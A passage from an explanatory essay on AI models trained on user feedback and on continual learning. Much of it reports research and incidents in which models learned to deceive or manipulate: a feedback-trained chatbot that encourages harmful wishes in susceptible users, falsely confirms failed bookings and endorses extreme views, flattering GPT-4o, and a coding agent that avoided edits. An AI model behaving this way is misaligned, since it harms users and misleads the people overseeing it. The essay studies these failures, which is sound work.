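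In a simulated news recommender, the same procedure produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests. The team also tried moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none benefited from the changes it had caused. This worked on the simple problems but not in the recommender.

A company does something similar when it releases several candidates to different users and keeps the one with the best return rate. A candidate that makes people more dependent on it will score well if the test lasts long enough for the dependence to form. OpenAI chose the GPT-4o update it later withdrew partly because users came back to it more often, although there is no evidence that the update had changed their tastes. Longer tests are better at detecting slow harms, but if the company measures success by continued use, they are also more likely to favor candidates that influence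 users gradually.

### A simulation with susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what repeated training on approval does to a chatbot. The chatbot started as a small Llama 3 model that had already had safety training. In each round, the latest version talked to simulated users, other language models rated the conversations in the users' place, and the team used KTO to train the chatbot on the highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

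| Task | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user doing it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

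The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded the fault. The team then made the therapy task more realistic by having most users reward good advice and describing only a small minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions didn't say these users were gullible.

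A small minority of susceptible users is enough for training to reward harmful replies, because the model can respond to each user differently. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a harmful reply earns +1 from them and −1 from anyone else, while a good reply earns the reverse. Giving everyone good replies earns an average of 0.96, while giving harmful replies only to susceptible users earns 1. Training therefore discourages giving everyone harmful replies but still rewards giving them to susceptible users. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply. A chatbot with a memory feature may have a lot of information about its user.

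The attempted remedies had mixed results:

- **Adding safety data.** The team mixed standard safety examples into every round. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.
- **Filtering by a second model.** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations that it judged harmful, whatever the user's rating. This often helped, but none of the four versions the team tried was clearly best. In the booking task it stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, and the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead.

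The filter could recognise most of the blatant harm in the therapy and political tasks, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour there from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the other two tasks, the filter missed much of the harm.

Standard tests would not have kept these models from being released. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity hardly changed, and when only 2% of users were susceptible they didn't change at all. Adding safety data even improved some scores, but the models still behaved harmfully toward the users they singled out. A company would have to test its model on those kinds of users to find the problem.

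### What the simulation leaves open

The study shows that the training method can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often real users would reward that manipulation. Williams and colleagues wrote the prompts that determined what the simulated users liked, and they concede that the feedback in the advice task was unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real people plausibly react this way, and that 2% is enough to produce the manipulation. Their argument is reasonable, but it also requires the cues identifying these people to be as clear in real conversations as in the simulated ones.

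Approval was also the only reward, apart from the added safety data. A commercial model trains on several rewards, and the others may outweigh approval or at least make manipulation slower to learn. The simulated population was the same in every round, so no users left the product or changed their tastes because of an earlier model. The experiment therefore tests over-optimisation thoroughly but leaves out selection and long-term influence, which could either strengthen the effect or correct it.

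The team did not test with real users because repeated releases would have been costly and possibly unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. That study supports the basic mechanism, though the stakes were lower and the models did not target particular users.

*Who's in Charge?* later provided some evidence from an actual product. In conversations where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs with the assistant's help, the share of thumbs-up ratings was above average. The simulation assumed this kind of feedback. But the data are observational, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply. The study also doesn't show that Anthropic trained on those ratings, or that any training loop caused the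 behaviour.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues qualify their claim that real users expose reward hacks. They say that increasing the reward makes the model better if the reward "truly captures what users want". Reward hacking occurs precisely when the reward fails to do this, so their argument depends on whether users' reactions reveal the failure. For that to happen, users have to notice the fault and dislike it, and their reactions have to reach the company in a form it can use.

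| Fault | When users can tell | How they reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Composer's broken tool calls | Almost at once | Cursor had discarded the examples |
| False booking confirmations, in simulation | After giving the rating | With approval |
| Messages that Claude drafted and users regretted sending | Sometimes in the same conversation | With fewer thumbs-up than average |
| False beliefs that Claude confirmed | Perhaps never | With more thumbs-up than average |
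| Meta AI's goodbyes | At once | With more hearts |
| GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 | Often at once | With approval in the A/B test, then public complaints |

Cursor's claim holds best where users can quickly see that the output has failed. A programmer whose agent produces no working code will probably send an annoyed follow-up, and training can then penalise the behaviour that caused the failure. Even then, the company has to record the failure properly. Cursor's two examples only weakly support its claim, because monitoring revealed that Composer was avoiding edits, and the post doesn't say how staff discovered the broken calls.

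The claim is weakest for faults that users like. Meta's users could see the goodbyes and rewarded them anyway, so more such users would only have strengthened the signal in favor of them.

Between these extremes, much depends on when users see the consequences of a response. *Who's in Charge?* describes people who sent messages Claude had written for them, then returned to the conversation and said the words weren't their own. In conversations where users had acted against their values, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average. Part of this follows from the method, since the researchers often identified such cases by the regret users expressed. It still shows that users can correct a fault when they see its consequences before they rate the response. People who had come to believe a conspiracy theory mostly expressed no regret, and some thanked the chatbot.

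GPT-4o is the hardest case to classify. Users exposed its flattery within days, as Cursor's argument predicts, but they did so in public posts. An automatic loop that learned only from thumbs ratings and return visits would have reinforced the flattery, because both had favoured the update.

Replacing raw ratings with a carefully trained preference model solves only part of this problem. *Who's in Charge?* tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and let the preference model choose among them. Giving it more replies to choose from barely changed how often it chose a disempowering one. The model lacked the strong preference for such replies that users' ratings suggest, but it didn't steer the assistant away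 from them either.

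## Whether fast retraining is continual learning

Composer can get new weights several times a day, but a programmer who corrects it in the morning can't count on a better answer in the afternoon. Whether this is continual learning depends on the definition, and people use the term in at least four ways.

### Four meanings of the term

The loosest definition of continual learning requires only that use changes the model's weights. Dwarkesh Patel uses the term this way in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI podcast he hosts. He takes it to mean "the model's weights getting updated from deployment". A company meets this definition if it trains a model on its users' reactions.

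*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2023) calls a problem continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. Code completion may well be such a problem, since programmers keep adopting new libraries and a model that settled on one policy would slowly fall behind.

Experimenters usually train a network on a sequence of tasks and test how well it can still do the earlier ones. The danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. Researchers first saw this in toy models more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. On this definition, learning a new task counts as continual learning only if the network can still do the old ones.

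In its most demanding common sense, continual learning means getting better at a particular job over several months, as an employee does. In a 2025 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described spending over a hundred hours on small language-model tools for producing his show, and finding it hard to get humanlike work out of them. He doubts that written notes can replace this kind of learning. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), he imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone, each reading notes left by the one before. However long the line, he argues, nobody will play well at the first attempt. The analogy is strong for skills that need practice. It is weaker for much of what a new employee learns, because facts such as which database holds the invoices fit easily in a note.

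Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, has an even stricter standard. He told the publication Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it faces, and learn from those experiences without overwriting what it had already learned.

### Six tests for four products

These definitions disagree because they combine several separate questions. The table puts six of them to the products described earlier.

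| Question | GPT-4o updates | Cursor Tab | Composer | Tencent's Echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the weights change from use? | Partly. Thumbs ratings were one reward among several in April 2025 | Yes. Acceptances and rejections supply the reward | Yes. Users' reactions adjust all the weights | Yes. The model imitates code that users left in place |
| Does it go on indefinitely? | No. OpenAI updated the model occasionally, then retired it | Unclear. The cycle can repeat, but Cursor hasn't said how long a run lasts | Probably not. Versions 2 and 2.5 both start from Kimi K2.5 | Not shown. The main experiments used a fixed dataset |
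| Does old ability survive? | Partly. The April update passed maths and coding tests but flattered more | Unknown. Cursor has published no such results | Partly. Cursor checks for regressions but hasn't published the scores | Mostly unknown. Tencent reports only completion |
| Does the model gain new knowledge? | Yes, but probably from fresher data rather than ratings | Little. Training mainly changes what it suggests and when | Little evidence. The known lessons concern conduct | Probably. Users' code can contain things the model didn't know |
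| Does one user's lesson reach that user? | Only through memory, which leaves the weights alone | Only as a tiny part of a shared update | Only as a tiny part of a shared update | Only as a tiny part of a shared dataset |
| Do engineers decide each step? | Yes. They chose, tested and withdrew the April update | Partly. They set the reward, then the cycle repeats | Partly. Releases are routine, but engineers repaired the reward | Yes. They kept revising how they prepared the data |

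Tab, Composer and Echo all meet Patel's loose definition, but none of them learns an individual user's job. The same is true of the April GPT-4o update, although OpenAI undid it within days.

Composer may not be learning indefinitely, though this is an inference from how Cursor appears to build each version. Cursor says it built Composer 2.5 on the same open-source checkpoint as Composer 2. If each version starts afresh from that checkpoint, the changes that live training made to one version's weights don't carry over to the next. Cursor could preserve some of what the old model learned by reusing its logs or training the new model on its outputs, but it hasn't said whether it does. The five-hour updates may therefore belong to a series of separate training runs, each lasting a few months at most.

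Some of Composer's forgetting is also deliberate, since a model specialised in software engineering inside Cursor doesn't need to write good poetry. A test of whether a model has kept its old abilities has to specify which ones matter, and that list is much longer for a general chatbot.

Echo provides a little evidence of retention. When Tencent gave the model to external users, the accept rate rose in every programming language that Dong and colleagues list, including from 24.8% to 41.8% in Python and from 31.1% to 42.9% in Go, so training on pooled code apparently did not improve one language at the expense of another. But the team put little weight on standard coding benchmarks, which it considers a poor guide to real work, and reports no tests of abilities outside completion.

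### How much a reaction can teach

A reaction such as an acceptance or a heart contains very little information, which helps explain why these products learn general habits rather than individual jobs. Information theory measures this in bits. If an outcome has a chance p of being yes, learning the outcome provides on average

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. A fair coin flip provides exactly 1. A suggestion with a 25% chance of acceptance provides 0.81, and a message with a 0.1% chance of a heart provides about 0.011. The heart itself is informative when it arrives, at about 10 bits, but 999 times out of 1,000 it doesn't, and each missing heart provides only 0.0014.

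These figures are upper limits on how much a reaction can reveal about anything, including the quality of the answer. The true amount is lower because reactions are noisy.

The limits matter far more for one person than for a whole product. A CodeBuddy user makes about 273 completion requests a day. If each led to a suggestion with a 25% chance of acceptance, her reactions would provide at most 221 bits a day, about the size of 28 characters of 8-bit text. On the same assumptions, Tab's 400 million daily requests would provide up to 40 megabytes.

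Much of what Tab has to learn is also simple. Cursor needs about 7,200 reactions to estimate an accept rate near 25% to within one percentage point, and Tab's users would supply them in under two seconds. The CodeBuddy user would need 26 days to supply that many, and they would be enough to estimate only one rate, such as how often she accepts a suggestion at the end of a line. They would reveal almost nothing about the thousands of names and rules in her codebase.

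The code around the cursor contains much more information than the user's reaction does. The policy gradient makes the model's own suggestion more or less likely given that code, but it doesn't train the model to predict the code itself. A private detail in the code can still enter the weights when an accepted suggestion repeats it, so the bit count limits what the reaction adds, not everything the update could contain.

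Patel reaches the same conclusion by looking at products. He observes that every online-learning model shipped so far, such as Tab, has had to learn the same thing from millions of users. He attributes this to gradient training, which needs many examples to learn what a person could pick up from one session.

The argument is weaker when users provide words or code. Claude Shannon estimated that English text contains roughly one bit per character, so a 60-character correction provides about as much information as 74 acceptances or rejections. The SWE-chat data showed that developers often write such corrections.

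Finished code can provide even more information, and the amount depends on how unlikely the code was under the model. If the model gave the programmer's final line a probability of one in a million, that line provides −log₂(0.000001), or about 20 bits, as much as 25 reactions. A line that the model would have written anyway provides almost none. Dong and colleagues make the related point that rewards indicate which answer is better but not how to fix the worse one.

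They go further and suggest that such data could eventually matter more than pre-training on public text, because most working knowledge never gets published. Their experiments don't test that, because the model had trained on 500 billion tokens of code before it saw 50,000 examples from users.

Information in the logs also may not reach the model. Echo pools everyone's code, so if one team in a hundred formats dates in its own way, training mostly teaches the model the majority's way. The model will suggest the team's convention only if the surrounding code shows it. Echo probably also loses some of its most informative examples by reducing the share of very surprising text.

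### Whether old abilities survive repeated training

A model retrained on user feedback every few hours could lose some of its earlier abilities with each update. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) suggests that this risk is smaller with on-policy reinforcement learning than with imitation. The researchers trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method, then compared models that had learned the new task equally well. Scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed after reinforcement learning but fell substantially after imitation. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behavior.

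The source of the training answers explains this. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the model gives the first a probability of 60%, the second 10%, and wrong answers 30%. If reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio between the correct ones, the probabilities become 86% and 14%. If the model instead learns to imitate an annotator who always writes the second answer, they become 0% and 100%. Both models are now always right, but the KL divergence of the new model from the old is 0.36 with reinforcement learning and 2.30 with imitation.

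Shenfeld and colleagues proved a version of this for yes-or-no rewards. Under simplifying conditions, of all the policies that always succeed, policy-gradient training arrives at the one closest to where it started. They also found that distance on the new task predicts forgetting on old ones. Distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy problem with images of digits and clothes, and 71% in the language-model experiments, where both distance and forgetting were harder to measure.

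Further experiments separated the effect of on-policy data from other features of reinforcement learning. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused as little forgetting as training that also penalised its wrong ones. Training on both good and bad answers from outside sources caused about as much forgetting as imitation. In the toy problem, the team calculated the set of correct labels closest to the model's existing behaviour, and imitating those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

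In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. They too credit on-policy data rather than the KL penalty, and add that approximately on-policy data may be enough. This favours Cursor's loop, which keeps its data fully or almost fully on-policy. Echo imitates outside text, but the risk should be smaller when a programmer has only lightly edited the model's suggestion, because the result is close to what the model would have written.

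In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much more forgetting under reinforcement learning. They argue that some earlier tests were too easy because they used datasets published years before the model, whose pre-training data may have included similar material. They trained models that handle both images and text on five recent tasks in a row: medical questions, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. The table gives the average accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters, measured on each task just after training on it and again on all five at the end.

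| Training method | Just after each task | After all five | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO, without a KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GRPO, with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |
| CPO, the team's own method | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 |

GRPO and GSPO are standard forms of reinforcement learning that compare several answers to the same prompt. Models trained with either method forgot less than those trained by imitation, but they still forgot a great deal. The averages understate the loss because they include the last task, which the model has had no chance to forget. Over the first four tasks, scores fell by an average of nearly 18 points with GSPO. Training with GSPO also reduced general ability, lowering the average score on a set of outside benchmarks from 59.5% to 50.9%.

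Luo and colleagues think the usual KL penalty fails because it limits change on prompts from the task the model is learning now, whereas forgetting comes from changes in how the model handles earlier tasks. In the table, the penalty reduced the fall, but the team found no consistent benefit across model sizes. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the amount of change on the new task predicted forgetting well. Luo and colleagues suggest that both results can hold if this measure predicts forgetting when the old and new tasks are similar but not when they differ.

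They also prove a limit on forgetting. If D is the KL divergence between the old and new models over a whole answer, measured on the old task, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

change in average reward on the old task ≤ √(D / 2)

With D at 0.0002, a single update can change the old task's success rate by at most 1 percentage point. The limit for a long series of updates depends on their directions, because for small changes D grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. A hundred equal updates in unrelated directions would bring D to about 0.02 and the limit to 10 points. If they all pushed in the same direction, D would reach about 2 and the limit 100 points, which offers no protection. A product's reward tends to push in the same direction from one round to the next, so a small effect per round is weak evidence that the total effect will be small.

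CPO, the method that forgot least, is designed to preserve old behaviour without storing old data. After each task it marks the weights that moved most, on the assumption that these matter most for that task, and penalises later changes to them. Marking random weights instead gave almost no benefit. But the set of protected weights only grows. The model still has plenty of room to learn after five tasks, but after hundreds of rounds the method might protect so many weights that the model could hardly learn anything new.

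The main experiments do not come close to hundreds of rounds. Shenfeld and colleagues trained on one new task at a time and say that the behaviour of the largest models remains unknown. Luo and colleagues used five tasks. By comparison, Composer's schedule allows about 34 releases a week. But Composer's rounds all involve similar work, so in each one the model practises most of what it needs. The abilities most at risk are those that users rarely need, such as writing in an uncommon programming language, and their loss would barely show in ordinary usage figures.

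Results from robotics are more encouraging. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when robot-control models learn a series of tasks by ordinary reinforcement learning. Forgetting returned when the researchers removed any one of the ingredients they had identified, which include policy-gradient updates and a large pre-trained model. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is even more confident, and in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. He and Javed have a stake in this claim because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn without stopping.

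A company can also avoid forgetting by mixing old training data with the new, or by starting each version from a clean checkpoint and training on everything it has collected. Both methods work, but they become more expensive as old data accumulates. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that researchers concentrated on what turned out to be the wrong problems. For products like Composer this seems at least partly right, since forgetting is only one of the six tests and engineers have ways around it. They have made less progress on getting a model to learn from one person.

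### Whether context is enough

Changing the weights may be unnecessary if the goal is an assistant that knows one person's job. A model can already learn from whatever is in its context, often from a single example. Patel disagrees with this view but fairly summarizes the argument for it, which is that employees take six months to become useful, so perhaps a model could keep those six months in its context.

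Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* reports that context lengths have grown 30-fold a year and that models are getting much better at using them. Several models could already take in 1 to 2 million tokens when Transformer's article appeared in early 2026. A job that produced 30,000 tokens of text each working day would produce 3.75 million in six months, so if context lengths keep growing at anything like 30-fold a year, length will soon stop being the obstacle.

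Memory is a more serious constraint. A model stores intermediate results for every token in its context. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes per token, so six months of that job would take 1.2 terabytes for a single worker, more than eight times the size of the model's weights. Pre-training left only about 0.075 bits in the weights for each token the model saw. Context takes so much more memory because it keeps nearly everything, whereas training compresses experience into something small enough to share. Newer designs reduce the memory needed by discarding or compressing parts of the context, and Patel doesn't think the architecture is the main obstacle.

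His deeper objection is that keeping everything isn't the same as understanding it. He compares a model with a long context to the rare people who can recite tables of random numbers but struggle with abstractions. The comparison is suggestive, though human memory is not much evidence about language models. He also cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones.

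An AI product can also keep learning through notes and search tools, which cost less than retraining. *When Memories Get Good* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, but it presents this as a thesis and does not review the research thoroughly. The agents in *Learning on the Job*, described earlier, improved this way with frozen weights. A note about a fact or preference also takes effect immediately.

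The strongest argument for changing the weights is that a company can't teach some skills before release. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt the same programming task a thousand times in identical copies of a codebase, but nobody can replay a lawsuit or an election campaign that way, and the result may take years to arrive. Patel concludes that models will have to learn such work from scarce experience on the job. AI companies are betting instead that training on enough repeatable tasks will produce a model that can work out the rest in context. Patel calls this an open question, and coding products can't settle it, because code is among the easiest kinds of work to repeat.

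### Getting one user's lessons into the weights

Patel's favoured method is on-policy self-distillation, which is meant to move what a model has learned in context into its weights. The same model serves as both teacher and student, but only the teacher has the whole of a long session in its context. The student attempts a task, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's.

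This resembles the hints in OpenClaw-RL, but uses a whole session instead of one sentence from the user. If a session has established that a team installs software packages with pnpm, the student learns to choose pnpm without being told. Like the hints, the method provides a correction for every token, and it doesn't need an outside judge of whether the task succeeded.

The method depends on the teacher having drawn the right lessons. It also works poorly after a student's mistake, because the teacher can then only advise on how to continue from a mistake it would never have made. Patel mentions a possible remedy, in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the mistake onwards. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) studies the method's limits in continual post-training, and its title implies that more detailed feedback does not necessarily produce better learning.

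Patel expects such updates to preserve what the model already knows, partly because reinforcement learning changes few weights. That reason is doubtful, because Shenfeld and colleagues traced the small number of changed weights to a low-precision number format that rounded the smallest changes away. With a more precise format, training changed weights throughout the model and performance stayed the same. The change in the model's outputs was what predicted forgetting.

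He also proposes a more speculative method, which he calls dreaming. After a session, the model would build simulations of the user's work and practise in them. He takes the idea from EfficientZero, a game-playing system that plays dozens of imagined games for every real step. Because of this extra practice, it would probably beat a novice after both had played an unfamiliar Atari game for two hours. An office is far harder to simulate than an Atari game, and Cursor's engineers found that people are the hardest part to simulate.

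Even with a good method, separate weights for each user would be expensive. A server runs efficiently when it answers many requests at once with the same weights. Patel estimates that the best number of simultaneous requests is over 2,400 for a model like DeepSeek V3, and thinks a person with a private copy might pay more than a hundred times as much for computing. A large company could fill a server with its own requests, so personalised weights would probably reach organisations first. Engram, a start-up featured in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to put a team's knowledge into a model's weights.

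Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the cost by freezing the shared weights and training a small set of added ones. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, it trains two grids of 4,096 by 8 and adds their product to the original. It therefore trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. Many users can then share one server. Transformer reports that such additions work for small updates but not for larger changes in skill.

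Patel imagines how this could work by the end of 2027. An AI works alongside someone for a week, and the person then gives it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-up, the base model absorbs everything the AI learned. The information argument looks quite different here, because the rating only determines whether the model absorbs that learning, and the session supplies the content. But this rating would have the same faults as other ratings. A week of flattering, agreeable work could earn a thumbs-up as easily as a week of good work, and the model would absorb far more from it than from a single rated reply.

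### Forecasts and disagreements

People disagree about whether the lack of continual learning is a real obstacle and, if it is, how soon it will be overcome. According to Transformer, Patel called it a "huge huge problem" in June 2025 and didn't expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him some months later. Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems".

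Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. The forecast is open to dispute because "satisfying" is undefined. Continual learning on the loosest definition already existed in September 2025, when Tab was training on feedback from its users. The workplace definition had still not been met by August 2026, when Patel was writing about continual learning as something to come.

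Some of the optimism comes from new architectures. Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, gives a model some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly, so that new information doesn't have to overwrite old information. Its test model, HOPE, had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Liu told Transformer that such methods probably just make a model forget a little less, and that people still have to prepare its training data. Nested Learning's lead author also doubted that the method would be enough.

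In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert argues that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for progress on AI's current path, and that solving it would lead to a new type of AI rather than a better version of today's. He expects larger systems with more context to behave in ways people can't distinguish from human learning. His argument and Patel's are partly about different things, since Lambert is interested in whether the product improves and Patel in whether the experience lasts after the session ends.

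Lambert also has reservations about continual learning succeeding. Transformer quotes his warning that a fast, personalised feedback loop to a company's AI system could have dystopian results. He would welcome continual learning if companies' incentives weren't misaligned, but as things stand he would rather it weren't offered to the public. His worry already applies to loops that train on approval, whether or not they are called continual learning.

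In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Sutton argue that data from humans can take AI only so far, and that agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards that come from effects in the world. Dong and colleagues present Echo as a step in this direction, but Echo imitates what programmers wrote, so it still learns from human data. Composer is closer to what the essay proposes because it learns from the consequences of its own actions, though those consequences are mostly the reactions of the person using it.

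*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a model that never finishes training. Its weights change every day as it learns from data generated by the previous day's version. Daily updates are no longer remarkable, since Tab's cycle allows 12 to 16 a day. But how much the imagined model learns from each update is still fictional. It becomes steadily better at AI research, while Tab learns which suggestions people accept.

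In Patel's own version, a base model learns every day from millions of working sessions. He expects this to push companies to release their best models sooner, because a model kept for internal use gains no experience from customers. He notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about four months before releasing it publicly in June 2026. He also thinks safety checks tied to a model's release would lose their meaning, and would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections of the company. Customers would find it harder to switch to another company's model, since that would be like dismissing an employee with months of experience and training a replacement.
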